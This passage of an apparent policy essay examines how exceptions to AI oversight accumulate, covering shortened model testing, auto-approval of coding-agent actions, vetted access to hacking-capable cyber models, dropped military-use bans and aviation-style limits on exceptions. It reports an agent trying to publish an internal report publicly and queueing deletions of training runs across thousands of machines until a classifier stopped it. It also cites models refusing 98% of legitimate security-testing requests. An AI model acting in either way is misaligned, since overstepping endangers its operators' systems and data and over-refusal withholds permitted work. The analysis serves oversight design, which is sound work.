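Review looks weaker in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and those that did were mostly reviewed by another AI agent. Many such projects have no serious review process to begin with, but people within the same projects were still more likely to review one another's work than an agent's.

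### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Two years earlier, testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The framework it published a few days later relied more heavily on automated tests so that evaluation could keep up with frequent releases. This reasoning is partly fair, because a computer can repeat last year's thousand test questions overnight, and a company that spent six months testing each model would be testing systems its competitors had already overtaken. But automated tests are a poor substitute for people who explore a model for weeks without knowing what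 they will find, as in the GPT-4 tester's example.

It is hard to tell whether testers have since regained any time. Tests can clearly still stop a launch. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after safety testing found critical hacking abilities, and the company shelved a successor in September. The outside organisations that OpenAI invited in November to work inside the company should see models earlier than the last days before release. But none of this shows how long testers get with each model, since a company could act firmly on the results of short tests. The 2025 reports describe one large cut, and there is too little later evidence to call it a trend.

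### Runs that cannot wait for a person

The argument from reliability is that some checks make the work fail rather than only slowing it. If an agent needs approval every ten minutes during a six-hour task, a programmer who starts it at six in the evening and goes home will find the next morning that it stopped at ten past six. Claude Code's original default made long unattended runs impossible for this reason, and auto mode removed the obstacle. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, now has research agents that work overnight and return finished code for engineers to read in the morning.

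The classifier during the run and a person's review at the end replaced the lost approvals. Anthropic describes several internal cases in which the classifier was needed. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. In another, it started to shut down processes on roughly two thousand machines or containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. The classifier stopped both, which is reassuring, but it is less reassuring that agents attempt such actions when nobody is watching.

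The review at the end is a weak replacement because a reviewer can find a fault in the finished code but can't recall a report that is already public. This kind of review also declined at the company He and colleagues studied, where teams relied less on human readers because automated systems were checking the code. Teams using auto mode can let agents act alone because a human will review the work later. Each exception is reasonable only if the other check still works, which is the problem Rasmussen saw in layered protection.

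Anthropic says that auto mode users on team and corporate plans produce about 25% more pull requests. The mode may cause only part of that increase, since keen users probably adopted it first, but even a smaller increase would give reviewers more to check.

Reliability is also an issue when a safeguard blocks legitimate users. Anthropic's general models block most hacking-related work, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that they sometimes block ordinary secure programming too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of models on advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a system. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, which makes it of little use to professionals paid to break into systems with the owner's permission.

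Removing the external filters made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused 98% of the requests. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95%. A criminal might send the same requests, so this figure measures both how useful the model is to defenders and how dangerous it would be if misused. The public's protection now depends on OpenAI's judgement of who is asking rather than on the model's refusal.

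### Hacking tools for vetted defenders

Developers justify these exceptions mainly by the need to fix security flaws before attackers get models that can exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models as good at hacking as its own Mythos, possibly without safeguards. The early results support this reasoning. The first participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and OpenAI's researchers later used a model to find 81 previously unknown ones in the Firefox browser.

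Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, a very capable model. At first it gave access only to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that it described as building or maintaining critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations, choosing those whose failure would be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

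In August, access to Mythos 5 became much wider, though on stricter terms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), all corporate customers could have the model scan their own code. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not give the model instructions, so they could not ask it for an attack. This exception is clever because it gives customers the benefit they asked for without the ability that makes the model dangerous.

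Direct access followed in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. An individual researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That tier covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Only organisations can apply to develop attack tools, and each can have at most 75 approved users. For tests on systems such as power grids, the limit is 25, and the US government helps to review every application.

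OpenAI started instead with many users and a less capable model. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that reduced restrictions on a general coding model. Individuals could join through an automated identity check, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports, while more permissive models required an invitation. OpenAI then released a series of specialised models, each more capable or more permissive than the last. The version it previewed in May completed 57% of a set of advanced requests, and its successor completed 95% of them in August.

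OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first gave it to a small group within Daybreak Red, the upper tier of its programme, and planned to include all Red customers within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, up from High for the previous model.

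| | At first | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: who qualifies** | About 50 organisations that it selected | Verified individuals for defensive work; verified organisations for attack testing |
| **Anthropic: strongest model** | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.2 |
| **OpenAI: who qualifies** | Verified individuals; invited teams for more permissive models | Approved individuals and organisations in two tiers |
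| **OpenAI: strongest model** | GPT-5.3-Codex, a general coding model | GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical |

Anthropic can reasonably answer that this is not erosion, because it never promised to keep the group with access small. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the launch that the company hoped to offer similar models at scale once it had new safeguards, so wider access is consistent with its original plan.

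The plan looks less firm on its condition about safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it announced a general release of Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes as a version of the Mythos class. Anthropic could do this because Fable 5 blocks any work that might help an attacker, even if the work is legitimate. This safeguard is strong but imprecise, and every honest professional it blocks becomes a candidate for an exception.

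Vetting also has to improve as the number of users grows, just to keep the risk from rising. Suppose that one approved user in 10,000 is malicious or lets a criminal steal their access. A group of 50 users would have about a 0.5% chance of including such a person, while a group of 200,000 would include about 20. Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced tools.

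Both companies have tightened the conditions of access as they gave it to more people. Since September, OpenAI has required individual users to have hardware security keys. It has also pressed users of its coding agent to let an automated reviewer check risky actions, which increased oversight because those users had been giving the agent full access. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Anthropic keeps records of what most participants do, and from 15 December will require phishing-resistant logins even in its lowest tier.

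Competition has probably sped up the spread of these exceptions. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without hacking safeguards, which means three rivals have adopted much the same exception within a year. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to win corporate customers, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to nearly double this year to $51.3 billion. Axios points out that the programmes also let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A company that earns money from each customer it approves has some incentive to approve more of them.

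### Two bans on military work

OpenAI and Google also loosened their policies to allow for military defence. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The company then removed the phrase in a rewrite of the page that it described as clearer and more readable. The Intercept, a news site, noticed the change two days later.

OpenAI said it wanted general principles that were easy to remember, such as not harming others. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as building tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect open-source software. A complete ban on military use was clumsy, since it would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to plan its shifts. OpenAI kept its ban on using its models to develop or use weapons.

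But OpenAI could have exempted hospitals and software security by name instead of removing the whole category. Its military work soon went well beyond those examples. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons company, improve defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified networks within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Its usage policies of October 2025 still prohibited developing and using weapons, and required OpenAI's approval for national security work. OpenAI had thus replaced a public rule with case-by-case decisions about its own sales.

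Google made its promise earlier, in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used its AI to analyse drone footage. The company published a list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

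Google could have done defensive work without dropping the list, because the 2018 principles expressly allowed work with the military on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The new principles promise appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Those are good aims, but they don't make clear whether Google would refuse to build a targeting system, which the old list made fairly clear.

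### Sequences and single decisions

A growing exception accumulates in Volokh's sense only if its earlier steps make the later ones more likely. Automatic approval fits this description best. Users first made their own exceptions, either by clicking without reading or by writing rules that allowed almost anything. Anthropic then cited those habits as the reason for an official exception, first for users who had them and later for users who might not. Code review at He and colleagues' company followed a similar course, from overloaded reviewers to a policy of automatic approval. In both cases, the official policy may well be safer than what people were doing by then.

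Access for defenders also widened in steps, but it is a weaker case of accumulation. Anthropic said from the start that it intended to widen access, the most dangerous uses still require the most checks, and each company added conditions as it went. The learning view explains those conditions well, and the pressure view explains why three competitors moved together. The accumulation view would gain support if either company began admitting individuals to the attack-testing tiers because they had behaved well in the lower ones.

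Google's change and OpenAI's deletion were each a single decision that repealed a commitment rather than adding an exception to it. OpenAI's military work then expanded in several steps, but these required no exceptions because the company had already removed its entire ban on military use. That deletion gave up more than all the gradual changes to Claude Code did.

Coverage does sometimes come back: OpenAI extended the monitoring of its internal models in 2026 after outside testers found gaps.

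## Which ways of granting exceptions keep them limited

Everything on an airliner is supposed to work before it takes off, but regulators let airlines fly with certain faults under a system called the minimum equipment list. Airlines use these exceptions every day, and almost all of them have a deadline. The system is a useful model for AI developers because it uses, at least in part, most of the seven designs that might keep exceptions from spreading: expiry by default, approval by someone who does not gain from the exception, a public register, a cap on the total number of exceptions, review against the original baseline, a substitute for each safeguard removed, and a stated condition for restoring the rule.

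### Flying with something broken

According to *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a plane with broken de-icing gear can safely fly where no ice will form, and one without a landing light can fly by day. For each type of aircraft, a board of FAA specialists draws up a master list of such faults, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never looser. An FAA inspector must approve the airline's list and every revision to it. Any equipment related to airworthiness that isn't on the list has to work.

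An applicant who wants to add an item to the master list has to explain, among other things, what the next most critical failure would be and how much extra work the crew would have. The item's category determines how long an airline may postpone the repair, not counting the day someone discovers the fault.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Who may extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | The FAA |
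| B | 3 days | The airline once, by up to 3 days; after that, the FAA |
| C | 10 days | The airline once, by up to 10 days; after that, the FAA |
| D | 120 days | The FAA |

An airline that grants itself an extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it.

Many items also require a substitute safeguard. Mechanics may have to lock a faulty valve shut before the flight, or dispatchers may have to plan a different route if a GPS unit has failed. An airline might have to keep a plane with broken distance-measuring equipment below 24,000 feet. These restrictions protect passengers and also give the airline a reason to make the repair, because the extra fuel use, weight limits or awkward routes continue until the fault is fixed. Most exceptions to AI oversight have the opposite effect, because they save their users time every day they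 last.

### What airlines have done with the list

In 2008 a complaint accused American Airlines of abusing its list. *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the airline's average number of postponed repairs open on any day had risen by 32% in about four years, from 298 to 394.

The FAA doesn't limit the total number of repairs an airline can have postponed, and deadlines don't limit it either. An airline that postpones 40 repairs a day and completes each on the tenth day will always have about 400 open without ever being late. FAA inspectors had tracked the number at American but had not looked into which parts were involved or why. They were supposed to inspect the airline's use of the list every five years but had not done so in almost seven. American itself had reported at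 least 13 misuses since January 2007, including postponing work on a navigation component that wasn't on the list.

Some of the alleged misuse also defeated the substitute safeguards. According to AviationPros, the FAA claimed that in December 2007 American applied the wrong provisions to two jets and flew them 58 times in violation of the rules, including eight flights through airspace the aircraft should have avoided. The airline knew the jets needed repairs, according to an FAA statement in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA seeks $7 million in fines from American Airlines*. Travel Weekly's *FAA proposes to fine American 787500* describes another case, from April 2008, in which the FAA alleged that American had improperly put off replacing a faulty air data computer. Crews made ten passenger flights believing that both of the plane's computers worked. American disputed a $4.1 million fine that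 the FAA proposed in 2008 for misusing the list.

By November 2009 American Airlines had 254 postponed repairs open on an average day, about as many per aircraft as in 2004. The number of exceptions had fallen, which seldom happens with US national emergencies. But the fall began after the complaint and the overdue inspection, so outside attention may have contributed as much as the deadlines. The auditors found no immediate danger to flights, and American had gone eight years without a fatal accident. However, *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* reports that a later audit found improper postponements at SkyWest, the largest US regional airline.

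### Making an exception end

An exception that expires by default ends unless someone acts to keep it, so inertia no longer favors the exception. California treats emergency changes to its regulations this way. The history printed with *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 14 § 13166*, a rule on coastal permits, records an emergency amendment of January 1980 that would lapse in May unless officials certified that they had completed the proper procedure. Officials eventually completed that procedure for two earlier emergency amendments, certifying them after 98 and 105 days, so both survived.

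An expiry date does little to limit exceptions when renewal takes only a signature, as it does for a president continuing a national emergency. If reviewers grant 98% of renewals, an exempt clause has a 2% chance of returning to force at each review, which is no better than the severe ratchet in the earlier illustration. With clauses becoming exempt at a rate of 10%, the ratchet formula gives a long-run exempt share of 83%. If reviewers instead refuse one renewal in five, the chance of return rises to 20% and the long-run share falls to a third.

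The reason for an exception can also change while the exception stays, and stating a condition for restoring the rule solves this problem. For a broken part, the condition is the repair. If the airline is waiting for a spare, its managers are supposed to check that it has a valid order with a firm delivery date. An AI company could similarly suspend human approval "until the new approval tool handles 500 requests an hour", and anyone could check whether it did. "Until competition eases" would be useless, because nobody could tell when it had been met.

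### Who decides, and who can see

Requiring approval from someone who does not gain from the exception should prevent what happened at NASA, where Lawrence Mulloy imposed a launch constraint and then waived it himself six times. Aviation relies on FAA inspectors for this, but they have sometimes been too lenient or too short of staff. According to an agency report released by the US Office of Special Counsel, the FAA office overseeing Southwest Airlines let it operate 88 aircraft knowing that required inspections had not been done properly. A February audit described in Fortune (2026) found that the FAA had too few people to oversee maintenance at United Airlines effectively, and had sometimes improperly inspected by video instead of in person.

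AI developers often lack even an internal version of this check. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors. A safety officer who reports to the head of product would be a poor substitute, because the head of product gains from every approval.

When each manager knows about only one exception, a public register lets everyone see the total. It also warns people who depend on the missing safeguard. Airlines put a placard on broken equipment and note the fault in the documents that release the flight, so the crews of the American jet with one working air data computer should have known about it. But publicity alone is a weak limit. Anyone can look up US national emergencies, and half of those declared since 1979 are still in force. For AI systems, attackers could also use a detailed register to learn which checks are switched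 off. A company could publish the number and type of its exceptions and show the details only to staff and outside reviewers.

### Keeping count from the start

A company can cap how many exceptions are in force at once. When it reaches the cap, a team that wants a new exception has to show that another team no longer needs its own. This gives people inside the company a reason to oppose old exceptions, which they otherwise lack. But managers may treat the cap as an allowance to use up, or combine several exceptions into one so that they count only once.

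Aviation rules cap the size of some individual exceptions, though not the total number of postponed repairs. The FAA's *N 8900.223*, a notice on short delays to scheduled maintenance, lets an airline extend the interval between checks by at most 10% or 500 flight hours, whichever is less. It also forbids using these delays so often that they effectively lengthen the interval for the whole fleet. If each 10% extension were calculated from the previous extended interval rather than a fixed baseline, eight of them would more than double the original interval.

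Keeping the original standard on record helps only if somebody compares current practice with it. The FAA (2023) alleged that United removed a fire-warning check from its Boeing 777 preflight checklist in 2018 and flew without the check until April 2021, although the airline's maintenance manual still required it. Apparently nobody noticed the mismatch for almost three years. The original standard can also be wrong, as supporters of the learning view would point out. The review should therefore make a company justify all its changes since the original standard, taken together, without requiring it to reverse them.

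Substitute safeguards also need to be reviewed together, because one may depend on a check that another exception has removed. For example, automatic approval of agents' commands and lighter review of their code can each rely on the check that the other weakens. Under FAA guidance, airline staff should similarly consider how several faults might combine and what would happen if something else broke during the flight.

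### What the law asks of AI developers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they materially change a framework, they have thirty days to publish the new text and a justification.

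Those thirty days start when the change is made, so the public may learn of a loosened rule only after it has taken effect. The law would apparently let a company relax a safeguard, release a model the following week and explain the change two weeks after that. The law also does not define a material change, whereas California's franchise law, *Corporations Code section 31123*, lets an official define which changes count.

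SB 53 is stronger on honesty. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The state's attorney general can sue developers that break the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. However, Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as violating a framework is legally unclear.

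In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Zhu explains that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update describing how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office therefore has both versions and could compare them itself. The Code requires more than California does, but a vague entry such as "safeguard requirements are now less prescriptive" might still satisfy it.

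Legal minimums can also weaken stricter promises. Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it halved how often it must discuss improvements, and both California and the EU require a review only once a year.

There is little sign so far that these duties have made revisions easier to follow. Developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions Zhu traced from before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but it evidently didn't solve the problem. Neither regime requires exceptions to have an expiry date, a cap or a condition for restoring the safeguard. Bills pending in Congress could add federal duties. The Coons–Reed bill, for instance, would make approvals expire after three years, but only for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons.

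### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Readers need to know what changed in a framework, as well as the developer's justification for changing it.

Other fields already have similar rules. The CFPB's *§ 1010.23 Amendment*, a US regulation, requires companies that sell land to file a specific description of any change in a material fact within 15 days. After the first round of comments on its draft regulations, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) showed the public what it had changed. An AI company can do the same for one policy, since a small agency did it for dozens of sections at once.

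One objection is that developers will comply in form only. The easiest way to meet the duty is to publish a redline, which marks a changed date as prominently as a weakened promise. Zhu examined the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found fifteen marked passages, six of them editorial. The other nine contained all five material changes. The company's written summaries didn't identify two of those five. So the redline was more complete than the summaries, but a reader still had to work out which edits mattered and, for two of the changes, whether they strengthened or weakened the policy.

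It can be hard to state whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, because some changes do both. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted, 54 strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. A developer would naturally describe most of these as improvements. People can also disagree about which changes are material. Regulators can sometimes settle that with a numerical threshold, as in the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Material Modification*, which covers any change of at least 20% in the value of a health plan's benefits. But a change from "will" to "may" can't be measured as a percentage. Printing the old and new wording side by side would help, because readers could then challenge the developer's description of the change.

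The most serious objection to making developers list changes to their commitments is that they might respond by promising less, since it is hard to see when a vague commitment has been weakened. Regulators would therefore also need to set minimum content for frameworks. Still, the duty to list changes would mostly burden companies that revise their promises often and explain the revisions badly, and those companies' promises are already hard to rely on.

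The lists would be more useful with an archive of earlier versions and a running comparison with the original commitment. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to satisfy SB 53, but Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the company's website, so readers could not check the entries against them. The running comparison would show how much a series of small changes had altered the original commitment in total.

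Even a perfect list of exceptions would not stop a company from loosening its commitments, as Meta openly did with its rule on releasing high-risk models. A list gives critics, regulators and staff the information they need to object, but whether they can act on their objections depends on the other designs.

### The approval rule, rewritten

The hypothetical company started by having people approve all 10,000 actions its agents took each day. After four exceptions, people approved 2,835 a day, including only 25 of the 500 dangerous ones. Suppose the company receives the same four requests again but handles them differently.

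It lists the dangerous types of action, such as deleting backups, and requires human approval for them except during a security incident. It caps exempt actions at 6,000 a day. A safety officer whose pay doesn't depend on output decides each request and renewal, and a register open to all staff shows the total next to the original 10,000.

| Request | What the company allows | Substitute safeguard | When it ends | Exempt actions a day |
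|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Routine actions only | Software checks each action and can undo it | After six months, unless renewed | 3,900 |
| Overnight reliability | Routine actions only | Software checks as above; an on-call engineer handles dangerous actions | After six months, unless renewed | 1,425 |
| Security response | All the actions requested, but only during a declared incident | A second engineer watches and can stop the agent | When the incident closes | 450 on incident days |
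| Trusted teams | Nothing | None needed | Does not apply | 0 |

The company refuses the trusted teams an exception because their routine work would add 1,115 exempt actions, and the cap leaves room for only 225 on incident days. The teams can apply again if another exception lapses.

This estimate of coverage after two years rests on four assumptions: the workload stays the same, incidents are open one day in ten, nobody makes new requests, and lapsed exceptions don't return. The exceptions for speed and overnight work each come up for renewal four times. If each renewal has an 80% chance of approval, an exception has about a 41% chance of surviving all four.

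| After two years | Average actions people approve each day | Average dangerous actions people approve each day |
|---|---|---|
| The original four exceptions | 2,835 | 25 |
| Rewritten, with every renewal granted | 4,630 | 480 |
| Rewritten, with each renewal 80% likely | About 7,770 | 480 |
| Rewritten, with every renewal granted and incidents never closed | 4,225 | 300 |

Expiry greatly changes the total but not the number of dangerous actions that people approve, which depends on the list and on how the company defines an incident. If managers leave an incident open for months, as presidents do with emergencies, that number falls from 480 to 300. If staff wrongly class as routine half of the dangerous actions covered by the speed and overnight requests, it falls to about 390. Someone has to identify the dangerous types beforehand, which may be much harder for a new kind of AI agent than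 for an aircraft with a long service record.

The rewritten rule also needs more staff. At thirty seconds each, 4,630 approvals a day take five people, compared with three under the original exceptions. A company that can't spare five people would do better to raise the cap than to shorten the list of dangerous actions, since approving all 500 dangerous actions takes only about four hours a day.

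### Would people just go around the rules?

Strict conditions can lead people to make exceptions in secret. An engineer who faces a form, a safety officer and a six-month deadline may instead share a colleague's password or label a risky command as routine. The register would then look excellent even though people were skipping the real checks. Many Claude Code users bypassed its approval prompts for similar reasons.

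People may not take a lawful route even when it is easy. In a case described in an FAA enforcement decision, a GoJet plane had to turn back because someone had left a pin in its landing gear. An inspector testified that the plane could have flown legally with the pin in place if the airline had used its minimum equipment list properly, but it hadn't used the list. This looks more like forgetfulness than evasion, so it only weakly supports the objection. The airline reported the apparent violations the same day through a voluntary disclosure programme.

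Voluntary disclosure programmes help because people are more likely to admit a workaround if they expect to fix it than if they expect to lose their jobs. But the programmes need limits. The report on Southwest found that the airline's FAA office had accepted several events that didn't qualify for voluntary disclosure, including two accidents in 2019. A company could forgive a first bypass if it is reported promptly, but treat repeated or hidden ones as misconduct.

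Exceptions are also easier to limit when the approved route is quicker than the workaround. The minimum equipment list settles most decisions in advance, so a mechanic who finds a broken light can look up what to do without asking the regulator. A company could do the same for common requests and keep slow reviews for dangerous actions. It also has an advantage over an airline because software can record every command an agent runs and compare the record with the register. This works only if the agents and the teams using them can't edit the record.

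In the invented company, staff would have to evade about 95% of the human checks on dangerous actions under the strict rule before as few of those actions were checked as under the original exceptions. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for the strict rule, because a hidden bypass is worse than a recorded exception, which can be reviewed. But if evasion were anywhere near that common, the company would have more urgent problems to fix than the rule's strictness.
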